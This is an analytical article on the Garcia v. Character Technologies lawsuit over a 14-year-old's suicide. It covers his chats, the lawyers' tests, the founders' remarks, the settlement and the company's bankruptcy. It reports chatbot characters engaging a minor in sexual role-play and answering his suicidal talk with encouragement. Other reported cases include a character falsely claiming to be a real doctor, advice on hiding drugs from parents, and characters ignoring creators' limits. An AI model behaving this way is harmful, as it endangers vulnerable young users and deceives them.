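# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the 2024 complaint over the death of Sewell Setzer III

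## The lawsuit, the people in it and how it ended

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a US lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. In the ten months before his death, he had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as the company's two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the app had caused his death and that the people behind it knew it was dangerous for children. The defendants fought the case for more than a year and then settled, so no judge or jury decided whether her allegations were true.

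*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) opened case 6:24-cv-01903 in the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. It runs to 93 pages before its exhibits and is called the "original complaint" because Garcia's lawyers later replaced it twice. Sources differ by a day on when she filed it. The court's stamp is dated Tuesday, 22 October 2024, but her lawyers dated their signature 23 October, and the press release from her side, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, gives the filing day as Wednesday. Most of her claims rested on state law, but a federal court could hear them because she and the defendants live in different states and more than $75,000 was at stake.

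### How Character.AI works

Character Technologies launched the app on the web in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and added a mobile version later. A user picks a character and types a message, and a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, replies in that character's voice. Some characters imitate celebrities or fictional figures, while others play a role, such as a tutor or a mental health professional. The character most important to this case imitated Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

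Users can also create their own characters. The original complaint describes the form they fill in, drawing largely on the company's own help pages, so this part depends less on the word of Garcia's lawyers than most of the complaint does. The creator enters a name, a picture, a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters. The name alone can shape the model's replies if it appeared in its training data, as with "Albert Einstein". The creator may then write a greeting, which opens every conversation, and a "definition", a longer free-text field that most people fill with sample dialogue. Finally, the creator chooses who may chat with the character: everyone, only people with a link, or only the creator.

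Creators can see how many people have talked to a character, but they cannot read the conversations. The greeting is the only line a creator writes word for word; the model generates everything else. Garcia's lawyers relied on this point because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for material that other people supply. If the app itself produces the characters' lines, they argued, those lines are the company's own content and the protection does not cover them.

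Users can also describe themselves in a "persona", which the app presumably takes into account. Paying subscribers got a voice feature in November 2023, and all users got it around March 2024. Two-way voice calls followed in June 2024, after Sewell's death.

The basic app is free. For $9.99 a month, subscribers can make unlimited characters, skip the queue at busy times, get faster replies and try new features early. Garcia's lawyers put the cost of running the app at $30 million a month. They put the number of subscribers at about 139,000 "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for allegations they believe are true but don't know first-hand. On those numbers, each subscriber would have to pay around $215 a month for the company to break even. The lawyers used the gap to ask where the company's value of billions of dollars could come from, and alleged elsewhere in the complaint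 that the defendants wanted young people's conversations as training data.

All this describes the app as it was when Garcia sued. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

### Who sued whom

Garcia is a lawyer. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she also founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which warns families about chatbots. In written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) remembered her son as a quiet, kind boy who loved music and made his brothers laugh.

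Garcia sued as the representative of Sewell's estate, pursuing claims on his behalf, and in her own name, seeking compensation for what she had lost as his parent. Terms of use often limit a user's right to sue, so she stated in the complaint that she had never accepted any for the app and that she disowned any agreement her son might have made as a minor.

Two organisations represented Garcia. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which the lawyer Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, sues social media companies under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. It aims to make safety financially worthwhile for the companies. The Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain, brings test cases against technology companies and files briefs supporting other people's cases. A third group, the Center for Humane Technology, gave expert advice. The lawyers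 stated outright that Character.AI is not a social media product. Its users talk to the company's software and not to each other, so the case was a new kind of claim for the Social Media Victims Law Center.

Garcia sued five named defendants. They included Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation based in Menlo Park, California, which designed and distributed the app. She sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (misspelled "De Frietas" in court papers), because they allegedly went ahead with a product that several people had warned them not to release to the public. Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, the design that modern large language models use, and De Freitas had led Google's work on the chatbot model LaMDA. Garcia sued Google because, on information and belief, it had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology, enough in her lawyers'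 view to make it a co-creator of the app. She also sued Alphabet as Google's owner, and the complaint treats the two companies as one.

The title page also lists "Does 1-50", placeholders that let a plaintiff add people or companies later if the evidence identifies them.

Google objected to being named as a defendant. Its spokesman Jose Castaneda told the ABA Journal that the two companies were unrelated and that Google had not helped design or run Character Technologies' AI. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company and returned there in August 2024, shortly before Garcia sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

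### What a complaint is, and what a judge does with it

A complaint gives one side's case. The plaintiff names the defendants, sets out the facts as she believes them to be, connects them to legal claims and asks for a remedy. At this stage, nobody has testified, and she has not yet been able to demand documents from the other side. She may know some of what she writes directly, and some may come from newspapers or inference.

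Garcia's lawyers alleged, for example, that Sewell had used the voice feature, which they inferred from emails he received in January 2024 announcing it. Public records suggested that non-paying users got the feature only in March, after he had died. He may have used it, but the emails are weak evidence that he did, and her lawyers would have needed stronger evidence at trial.

Defendants usually answer a complaint with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a claim early because the law would give no remedy even if the alleged facts were true. To decide the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in her favour, and considers whether they make out a plausible legal claim. The judge need not accept legal conclusions, such as a bare statement that a company "was negligent".

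A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can obtain internal documents, question witnesses under oath and, if enough of the case holds up, put it to a jury, but she has not yet proved anything about what happened. The defendants cannot automatically appeal straight away, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out, so they have to carry on with the lawsuit or settle it. FIRE is a free-speech organisation that thinks the judge in this case got the law wrong.

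### From the filing to the settlement

Garcia's lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. It replaced the earlier complaint, so it was the version the defendants asked the court to dismiss. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of its claims to go forward.

The months after the ruling were mostly taken up with procedure, judging by the dated entries in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the legal news service Law360's list of its own coverage. In June 2025 another federal judge withdrew from the case after one of the lawyers disclosed having discussed it with the judge the year before, when the judge was still in private practice. On 1 July Garcia's side filed a second amended complaint, in which Sewell's father appears as co-plaintiff. In August one of the founders asked the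 court to dismiss certain claims against him, arguing that he had never done business in Florida and so could not be sued there as an individual. Garcia replied in December that the founder had controlled the company so completely that the court should treat it as his "alter ego", meaning that its dealings in Florida would count as his.

A month later, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, KEYT reported. The defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Bergman had represented the plaintiffs in all five. Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case on the day of the filing, according to Legal Newsline. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the settlement was in principle, and that the parties had 90 days to either finalise it or reopen the case for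 good cause.

The terms were not available when the settlement was first reported, and none of the coverage gives a sum. In a dispute over legal fees, an Orlando law firm told the court in February 2026 that it was owed a share of the settlement and had not been kept informed about the deal, Law360 reported. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them. The settlement was still pending then.

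The last step was a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again. It is dated 15 October 2026, about six months after the 90 days ran out, and by then the main defendant was bankrupt. The press reports of the settlement are from January and February, too early to be used to confirm the dismissal date or explain the delay.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice it published, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under US law, Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its filing listed between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits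 alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits were evidently part of the problem, but with losses that large it is hard to say how big a part, especially since the cost of Garcia's settlement is unknown.

The company held an auction at the start of December and announced two winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The app, with its brand and AI models, is to go to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for a little over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash and that an investment fund, Octave Fund I, is backing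 the buyer. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the buyer made its opening offer of $10 million one day after it was created. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, so the buyer would get the app without the lawsuits over it.

The current dispute is over users' conversations. The company holds chat histories from roughly 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They want the buyer to keep Character Technologies' privacy promises, and they want protection against any resale of the chats. The company says that the buyer will run the app and is not a data broker, and that no accounts of users under 18, or data tied to those accounts, will be transferred.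 That promise presumably covers only accounts the company knows belong to minors, so it would not cover a child who gave a false age at sign-up.

Garcia had a related worry two years earlier, when she stated in her original complaint that one of her aims was to stop the defendants from training their models on her son's data. Those models are now among the assets for sale. The settlement's terms are not public, so it is not known whether they cover the models.

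As of 5 December 2026, both sales still need the approval of the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. If he approves them, the company expects to complete both around 31 December.

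## What the records of Sewell Setzer's last ten months show

Sewell's own conversations are the main evidence of how Character.AI affected him, and his mother has been able to read only some of them. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told senators that Character Technologies had claimed his last messages as trade secrets. She herself found most of what she has. In the New York Times Magazine article *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, Barron (2025) describes how she reset his iCloud password, opened his Character.AI profile and recovered some of the chats. She also found a journal in his bedroom. Her lawyers combined this material with a police report, his school disciplinary record and what his parents remembered.

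Two journalists have told the story at length. *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (Roose, 2024), a New York Times column published as Garcia sued, draws on an interview with her, the chat logs and parts of the journal. Barron spent three days with Garcia the following year and quoted previously unpublished chats. Both articles correct the complaint in places, but they are not independent of it because both writers relied heavily on Garcia.

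### April to December 2023

*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* dates Sewell's first use of the app, on information and belief, to 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. At first he tried many characters. According to Barron, he took part in sexual role-play with one that posed as a teacher and told a "therapist" character that nobody loved him. By the summer he was mostly talking to Daenerys, almost every day.

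The complaint alleges that his behaviour changed in May or June. He became withdrawn, stayed in his bedroom, suffered from low self-esteem and quit the junior varsity basketball team. This account rests on his parents' memory. A coach could confirm when he left the team, but a change of mood is much harder to date, especially in hindsight.

The school's records are firmer evidence. Barron reports that Sewell got his first demerit on 31 August after falling asleep in class, and that he had spent a very long session on the app the day before. The timing makes it believable that the app was keeping him awake. Two demerits followed in September and seven in October. The complaint says he was cited six times in all for lateness, because he couldn't wake up in the morning. That may be right, but he also got demerits that autumn for talking too much and for leaving class without permission, which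 tiredness doesn't obviously explain.

In late 2023 Sewell began paying for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card that his parents thought he used for snacks at school. They put $20 a month on the card, and his spending half of that on the app is good evidence of how much he valued it. The subscription also makes it a little more likely that he used the voice feature, since subscribers got it before other users.

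His parents also sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, according to the complaint. Roose places the sessions in 2024, but the complaint's dates are more exact. The therapist talked to his parents about dopamine and social media addiction and recommended that he spend less time on social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about Character.AI, so the therapist could not consider whether the app was the source of his illness, as the complaint alleges. The diagnosis is evidence that Sewell was unwell by the end of the year, but it doesn't establish the cause.

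### The role-play

Most of the conversations that Garcia's lawyers found were with *Game of Thrones* characters. Sewell wrote under names such as Daenero and Aegon. The complaint reproduces screenshots of romantic and sexual role-play with several characters, and alleges that he mentioned his age in his chats. The Daenerys character told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. The complaint documents such exchanges better than any of its other allegations, because it includes their text.

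The chatbot may not have written all of the saved replies. The app lets users replace a character's reply with their own text, and then shows the word "edited" below it. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that some of the saved replies carry this label, and wrote that they could not tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. After Roose asked about the case, Character Technologies reviewed the account and told him that someone, presumably Sewell, had edited some of the more sexual and graphic replies. Roose adds that most of the messages he received were unedited.

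Because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, editing one line to be more explicit makes more explicit replies likely later. Sewell also created some characters himself, according to a court filing attached to Garcia's testimony. The company told Roose only that "a user" had made the Daenerys character. The edits and the characters he created make Sewell more of a co-author than the complaint suggests. They do much less to excuse the app, which by the company's own account let a 14-year-old take part in sexual role-play, whoever wrote the most explicit lines.

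### The chats about suicide

Sewell raised the subject of suicide with at least two characters. In September 2023 he told one called "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he might kill himself. Barron reports that the character pleaded with him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Sewell replied that it didn't understand. His parents heard nothing about the exchange. The complaint does not include this chat, and it alleges that the defendants failed to offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

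That winter Sewell told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character replied that it would not let him hurt himself and would die if it lost him. Sewell then suggested that they could die together.

The complaint's main allegation about these chats is that the character kept returning to suicide after Setzer had raised it. In one screenshot, it asked whether he had really been considering suicide and whether he had a plan, and told him it would not love him any less for his answer. He replied that he was considering something but was worried about pain. According to the complaint, the character responded, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

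ABA Journal gives a fuller version, in which the reply opens with "Don't talk that way" and calls his worry "not a good reason". With those words included, the reply looks like a protest with muddled negatives. But Sewell had only the sentence on the screen, and taken literally it meant that his reason for holding back was a poor one. Since software has no hidden intention to discover, it is more useful to ask how a distressed 14-year-old would have understood the reply.

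The complaint attributes the repeated questions to programming meant to make the characters seem human. That is an inference from the chats, and the questions alone don't prove much. A crisis counsellor would also ask directly about suicidal thoughts and any plan, but would then try to get the person help, whereas this conversation went back to role-play. In a chat that Barron describes, the plan Sewell gave belonged to the medieval world of the series, and within minutes he and the character had returned to a sexual scene.

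### February 2024

On Friday 23 February, Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he wanted to get kicked out of school. His parents took away his phone and told him he would not get it back until the school year ended in May. He seemed to his mother to be coping. In his journal that day, he wrote that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about "Dany" and would do anything to be with her again. In an earlier, undated entry, he wrote that they both became depressed when they were apart.

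After Sewell's death, Garcia learned that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. Barron adds that on the last page of his journal, Sewell wrote over and over that he would "shift". He had used the word elsewhere in the journal to mean moving to Westeros, the fictional world of the series.

He spent Monday and Tuesday evening with his father and returned on Wednesday 28 February to his mother's home, where he found the phone. According to the police report, as the complaint describes it, his last act was to log on to Character.AI and tell Daenerys that he was coming home. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would think if he could come right away, and it answered, "please do, my sweet king". He died that evening.

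### Did the app cause his death?

The defendants said little in public about what caused Sewell's death. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a think tank commentary, recounts that Character Technologies responded to the amended complaint in January 2025 with a motion to dismiss. The company did not have to give its own account of the facts at that stage. In August 2025 Shazeer's lawyers expressed sympathy for the parents but denied that they could hold him liable for harm allegedly caused by the app. Their causation arguments concerned how he had used the company's corporate form, and they did not offer another explanation for the death. The remark about edited messages comes closest to a factual defence in the press coverage.

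Garcia's lawyers inferred cause partly from the order of events. By his mother's account, Sewell had never had serious mental health problems before, and he declined within weeks of starting to use the app. One would expect this sequence if the app harmed him, but also if he was already becoming unhappy and turned to the app for comfort. Sometime in the first few months, he told a character that nobody loved him, which fits either explanation.

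Other factors may also have affected Sewell. He was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, and he was in his first year of high school when he died. His mother wondered at the time whether he was being bullied or having trouble with a girl, though no evidence of either has emerged. Roose cautions that mental health problems in adolescents rarely have a single cause. The app could still have contributed, since unhappiness and heavy use could each have made the other worse. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher, told Roose there was evidence that AI companions are dangerous for depressed and chronically lonely people.

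The therapist's remarks about addiction are weak evidence that Sewell depended on Character.AI, because they were about social media. His journal is much stronger evidence. He wrote it privately, before anyone had thought of a lawsuit, and said in it that he missed the character. The journal and his attempts to get back onto the app make it hard to believe that Character.AI was incidental to his state of mind in his last week.

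The complaint alleges that Setzer was too immature to understand that Daenerys wasn't real, while Roose writes in the New York Times that Setzer knew he was talking to software and loved the character anyway. He was attached to her in either case, but his journal doesn't show which account is right, because a person may write about a fictional character's feelings without believing the character is real.

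The journal best supports a somewhat different cause from the one the last messages suggest. The complaint alleges at one point that Sewell took his life when he lost access to the app. Garcia told Barron that she came to think of his state as grief, as though a first love had abandoned him. On this view, the app harmed him by building up the attachment, and losing the phone made the crisis acute. But he had the phone back when he died, so the separation can't be the whole explanation unless he expected to lose it again.

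### What "home" meant

The complaint treats the last exchange as encouragement to die. Sewell and the character had been using the same language since late 2023. Barron reports that Sewell apologised then for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The character urged him to come home then too. Given what he wrote in his journal, his last messages probably referred to dying, or to passing into another world, which he did not clearly separate from dying.

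Earlier, however, he had treated getting back to Daenerys as a reason to stay alive. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) quotes a chat from the amended complaint in which he promises her, "I'll keep living and trying to get back to you". The court did not have to decide what he meant by these messages.

If the model had only the words of the final exchange, it had even less indication of what Sewell meant. In a love story about two people who are apart, a promise to come home naturally leads to a welcome. Barron found the same pattern across the chats, where the replies tried to dissuade Sewell when he typed "kill" or "suicide" but urged him on when he wrote about getting to Daenerys. A simple keyword filter can also miss indirect references to suicide. The app later began showing some users a suicide hotline message when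 they typed certain words, according to Roose, but this feature was not active in February 2024. Even if it had been, "come home" would probably not have triggered it.

Someone who had read the earlier chats would have had good reason to worry about the last one. It is not publicly known how much of that history the model had available when it generated its reply.

The published exchange is also incomplete. In September 2025 the parents' lawyers told the court about another message, which Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died, and called it the most significant evidence of causation so far. The public copy of their filing, attached to Garcia's testimony, has the words blacked out. A plain mention of death would make it much harder to argue that the software had no signal of what he meant. If the message is as indirect as the others, that argument is still possible, and the case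 against the company depends more on the earlier months.

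## What the lawyers' tests and the companies' own words show

Garcia's lawyers could not demand internal documents before suing, so they opened accounts on Character.AI and tested it. They also collected what the founders and Google had said and done in public since 2020. Little of this evidence concerns Sewell personally. The lawyers needed it to argue that the app was dangerous for any child and that the people behind it knew this.

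### Two hours on the app

*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* describes about two hours of testing across two accounts that gave the user's age as 13. The lawyers' side ran the first in June 2024 and the second in August.

In June the tester created characters with strict limits and then tried to get past them. "Beth Dutton", named after a character in the television series *Yellowstone*, was instructed never to fall in love, kiss anyone or be sexual, but she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson" was never to tell stories but told one about Montana at the first request. "Clean Talker" was never to swear but listed swear words when asked. When the tester asked again in a new chat, the character was reluctant at first but still gave a few.

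One June chat resembles Sewell's last one. The tester told a character that they didn't want to be here anymore. The character's replies expressed worry that it was too dangerous, and then invited the tester to come to its reality.

In August the tester used characters that the app recommended. The date of birth on this account was 15 August 2011, so the user turned 13 on the day of signing up. Garcia's lawyers wrote that the industry knows such a birthday is probably false, but the app accepted it. When asked whether it was a real doctor, a featured character called "Mental Health Helper" answered, "yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot". Small print on the screen said that characters make everything up.

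The August tester also chatted with a character called "CEO", at first as a child might talk to a parent. The chat became a sexual role-play in which the tester wrote 80 words and the app wrote 4,135. During the August testing, a pop-up notice that a reply had broken the company's guidelines appeared eight times, but the sexual content continued. The tester recorded the screen for just under an hour, so others can check this part of the evidence.

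Some replies were more cautious. A "dating coach" told the supposed 13-year-old not to rush into sex. Another character hesitated to help with a fake ID, but then explained how to buy drugs and hide them from parents.

### What the tests can prove

Character Technologies calls people who create characters "developers". The lawyers wanted to show that this name is misleading and that the company controls what characters say, because that would support their argument that the replies were the company's own content. A handful of trials is enough to show part of this, since a creator who forbids kissing plainly isn't in control if the character does it anyway.

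The tests don't show that the company controls what its characters say. Garcia's lawyers themselves explained that a large language model follows patterns in its training data and tends to go along with the user, so nobody can guarantee that it will obey a creator's instructions. The company's own rules presumably have the same problem, as the eight pop-ups suggest. Its lack of control may not help the company much, since it still chose to offer children a product that it could not keep within its own guidelines.

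The published transcript of another August role-play, with a character called "Step Sis", is weaker evidence than the lawyers made it out to be, because the character's creator and the tester both helped steer the chat. By the lawyers' own account, the creator writes the opening message, which already sets up a sexual situation. The tester also called the character pretty before it made any physical advance, and played along afterwards. The app's recommendation of this character to a user registered as 13 counts more against the company than the chat itself.

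The tests also can't show how often such things happened. The testers worked for Garcia's side, and her lawyers chose which chats to publish and didn't say how many others were harmless. The only character they described testing twice, Clean Talker, behaved somewhat differently the second time.

The app the lawyers tested in August was also not quite the one Sewell had used. His last chat was in February 2024, and Garcia's lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that the company changed its filter settings around July. They relied on App Store reviews complaining that the app had become less explicit. If the reviewers were right, the August tests understate what Sewell could have encountered. But these complaints are weak evidence about the filters in 2023, and his own saved chats are better evidence.

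### Longer tests by other people

In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a much larger test called *Darling Please Come Back Soon*, which Garcia cited to the Senate that month. Adult researchers posed as children on accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

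That is 25 times as much testing as Garcia's lawyers did, and it gives a rate, which theirs did not. But the groups campaign for stricter rules, and their researchers chose which characters to talk to and what counted as harmful. A typical teenager might have met more or fewer harmful replies. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the lawyers' findings as chance. The researchers found this much even though the company had already introduced a separate model for teenagers.

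Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, assessed the app in 2025 too and advised that nobody under 18 should use it.

Soon after Garcia sued, journalists at the news site Futurism examined the app and found many characters devoted to suicide, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Some advertised skill in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a real suicide hotline. Harrison Dupré doesn't describe the accounts as children's, so these findings are evidence about the app in general and weaker evidence about how it treated users the company believed to be minors.

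### What the founders knew before they launched

De Freitas had led the team at Google behind Meena, a 2020 chatbot, and its successor LaMDA. Garcia's lawyers quoted a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that Google executives had repeatedly rebuffed the two founders when they pushed to release their work. At least once, the executives reportedly said the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also declined to build it into Google Assistant, its voice assistant.

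The refusal is reasonably well documented, although the evidence is press reporting and not a Google memo. The lawyers also asserted that internal Google research had for years found the technology "too dangerous to launch", but they cited no such research. "Safety and fairness" could also have referred to offensive or biased replies, so the phrase doesn't show that anyone at Google foresaw a child falling in love with a character.

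*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022), a paper that both founders co-wrote, comes closer to describing that danger. The paper, about Google's model, came out eight months before Character.AI launched. Garcia's lawyers quoted a sentence from it about people's tendency to treat human-like software as human, even when they know it isn't. They wrote "customers" where the paper has "users". The sentence comes from a passage about making replies suitably polite, so it was not written as a warning.

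The lawyers could have quoted stronger passages. Later in the paper, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that people might talk to such systems without knowing they were artificial, or attribute a personality to them, and that someone could then misuse the systems to deceive or manipulate people. They also admitted that their way of measuring safety missed harms that build up slowly, and gave "developing a dependency relation" as the example, which is very close to what Garcia alleges happened to her son.

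The paper has dozens of authors, and nothing in it shows that Shazeer or De Freitas wrote these lines. But either of them would find it difficult to claim that the idea was new to him. The work also gave them a partial remedy. The researchers found that making a model larger did little for its safety, but training it on a fairly small set of examples labelled by people helped a lot. The system then scored its own possible replies and discarded unsafe ones before the user saw them. The researchers warned that this would not catch every rare bad reply.

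If people respond socially to software they know is software, a disclaimer may do little to stop them from getting attached. The finding supports the lawyers' complaint about anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that make software seem human, such as hesitations, typing dots or a claim to be a real person. It doesn't support their separate claim that Sewell didn't know Daenerys was unreal.

### Shazeer's interviews

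Once the app was public, Shazeer told the *Washington Post* in October 2022 that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". In May 2023 he told Bloomberg that the most important thing was to get the product to customers straight away and "let people figure out what it's good for". Garcia's Senate testimony also cites an April 2023 podcast in which he talked of building and launching as fast as possible.

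These remarks are on record and are good evidence of haste, but they are weaker evidence that Shazeer knew children would be hurt. Garcia told senators that he had bragged the app would "replace your mom", but the podcast put the same line in its episode title, and it was quite possibly a joke. A comment he made in August 2023 is more useful to her case. He said the company often heard from users who treated a video game character as their new therapist. The company therefore knew, while Sewell was using the app, that some people were bringing it their emotional problems.

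The lawyers misdated one quotation. They wrote that Shazeer had complained "before leaving Google" that he could not do anything fun there with language models. The interview they cite is from September 2023, almost two years after he left. He may well have felt that way in 2021, but the quotation is a recollection, not a statement of intent made at the time.

### Leaving Google and coming back

The founders left Google in November 2021 and started Character Technologies. In May 2023 the company announced a partnership with Google Cloud, which gave it access to Google's computing infrastructure. On 2 August 2024 the founders told their staff about a $2.7 billion deal under which Google would hire the founders and several key employees and license the company's language model. The company then stopped building its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama. The lawyers base this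 account on press reports and a television interview, and its broad outline is not in serious dispute.

The story that connects these events is mostly alleged on information and belief. According to Garcia's lawyers, Google and the founders "agreed and/or understood" that the founders would have to leave to get around Google's safety rules. Character Technologies would then develop the risky product at arm's length, and Google would eventually gain control of it. The lawyers also alleged on information and belief that several people, whom they did not name, had warned the founders not to release such products to consumers.

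The sequence fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that two engineers quit because their employer wouldn't release their work and the employer later regretted losing them. The headline of the *Wall Street Journal* article that the lawyers cite for the deal describes Shazeer as having "quit in frustration". If Google had planned it all, $2.7 billion was a strangely high price to get its own people back. A looser version of the allegation is more believable, in which Google knew what kind of product the founders wanted to build, had turned it down itself, and sold them computing power anyway.

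Google said it had access to Character.AI's underlying models but not to its products or data, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024). Google's spokesman also denied that it had any part in designing or running Character.AI's technology. The August 2024 deal doesn't contradict either statement, and because it came five months after Sewell died, it can't show what Google did while he was using the app. The cloud partnership is better evidence for that period. Whether supplying computing power could make Google legally responsible was a question for the court.

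### The age rating

When Sewell downloaded Character.AI, Apple's App Store rated it 12+. Garcia's lawyers alleged on information and belief that the rating rose to 17+ around July 2024. They inferred the date from one-star reviews by users under 17 who could no longer get the app. The reviews are an odd source but fairly persuasive, because the reviewers had no reason to invent the change.

How the app got the lower rating is less clear. Apple bases ratings on a questionnaire that developers fill in. The lawyers alleged that the company misrepresented the app to reach younger children, but they had not seen the company's answers. They also wrote repeatedly that the company marketed the app as safe for children under 13. A 12+ rating covers 12-year-olds but not the younger children this phrase suggests. The distinction did not affect Sewell, who was 14.

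The change might have made a difference if it had come earlier. Garcia said she would have stopped Setzer from using the app had she known the danger. But his parents didn't know about Character.AI, so the rating would not have warned them. It could still have worked if they had set parental controls on his phone, which can block apps rated 17+. The new rating didn't fully close the app to younger teenagers, since the lawyers' August tester signed up as a 13-year-old after the change.

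### Was the data the real prize?

Garcia's lawyers argued that the defendants tolerated the dangers because children's conversations were valuable. By the lawyers' figures, subscribers paid about $1.4 million a month, less than 5% of what the app cost to run, and the company would have needed 3 million subscribers to break even. The app didn't appear to be built around advertising either. Yet investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and the lawyers put its value at $3 billion by the time they sued. They concluded that most of the value must lie in users' data.

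The first half of this argument, that subscriptions clearly didn't justify the price, is sound. The company's bankruptcy papers from October 2026 also support this. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, they describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

The claim that the value lay in the data is much weaker. Investors often pay for companies that lose money, in the hope of profits later. The value could also have been in the model or in the founders themselves. Garcia's lawyers pointed to the founders elsewhere in the same complaint, alleging that they knew the company would never make a profit from its own models but used it to raise their own value to large technology companies. The reported terms of the Google deal fit that explanation better than the one about data, since Google got people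 and a licence to a model, and Google says it didn't get the chats.

Still, the data had some value. The company had described a "closed-loop strategy", in which it trained a model, let users talk to it and put the resulting data back into training. A model trained this way would retain some of what it learned from the chats, so Google could benefit without seeing them. The terms of service also gave the company a permanent licence to use what people typed for almost any purpose connected with the app, and to pass that right on. So the company probably used teenagers' chats to improve its product. It is far less certain that it wanted teenage users for that reason, and the lawyers admitted that they did not know what the data was worth.

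The bankruptcy sale is a poor test of the theory. The winning bids totaled a little over $52 million, far short of billions, but this was a forced sale two years later, and the company promised to exclude minors' data. The company still treats its users' chats as something it can transfer. It argues that its privacy policy already permits this, while 39 states and a Justice Department official asked the court for an independent privacy adviser, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

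### What the company changed, and what a jury could have made of it

Character Technologies expressed its condolences when the lawsuit became public. Its head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told Roose that its rules already prohibited promoting or depicting suicide and self-harm. The company also published a list of safety measures. It had recently added the suicide hotline message, and it promised a model less likely to show minors sensitive material, a clearer reminder that characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour of use.

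In December 2024 the company announced a separate model for users under 18. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their children spent on the app and with which characters, but not the chats themselves. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce checks to estimate users' ages.

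Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits how far a plaintiff can use the company's 2025 protections for teenagers at trial as an admission that it should have protected them in 2023. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side can't use it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might otherwise delay making their products safer for fear of helping the people suing them. Another is that a company may improve a product because it has learned something new, or out of caution, even if the old version was acceptable by the standards of its time.

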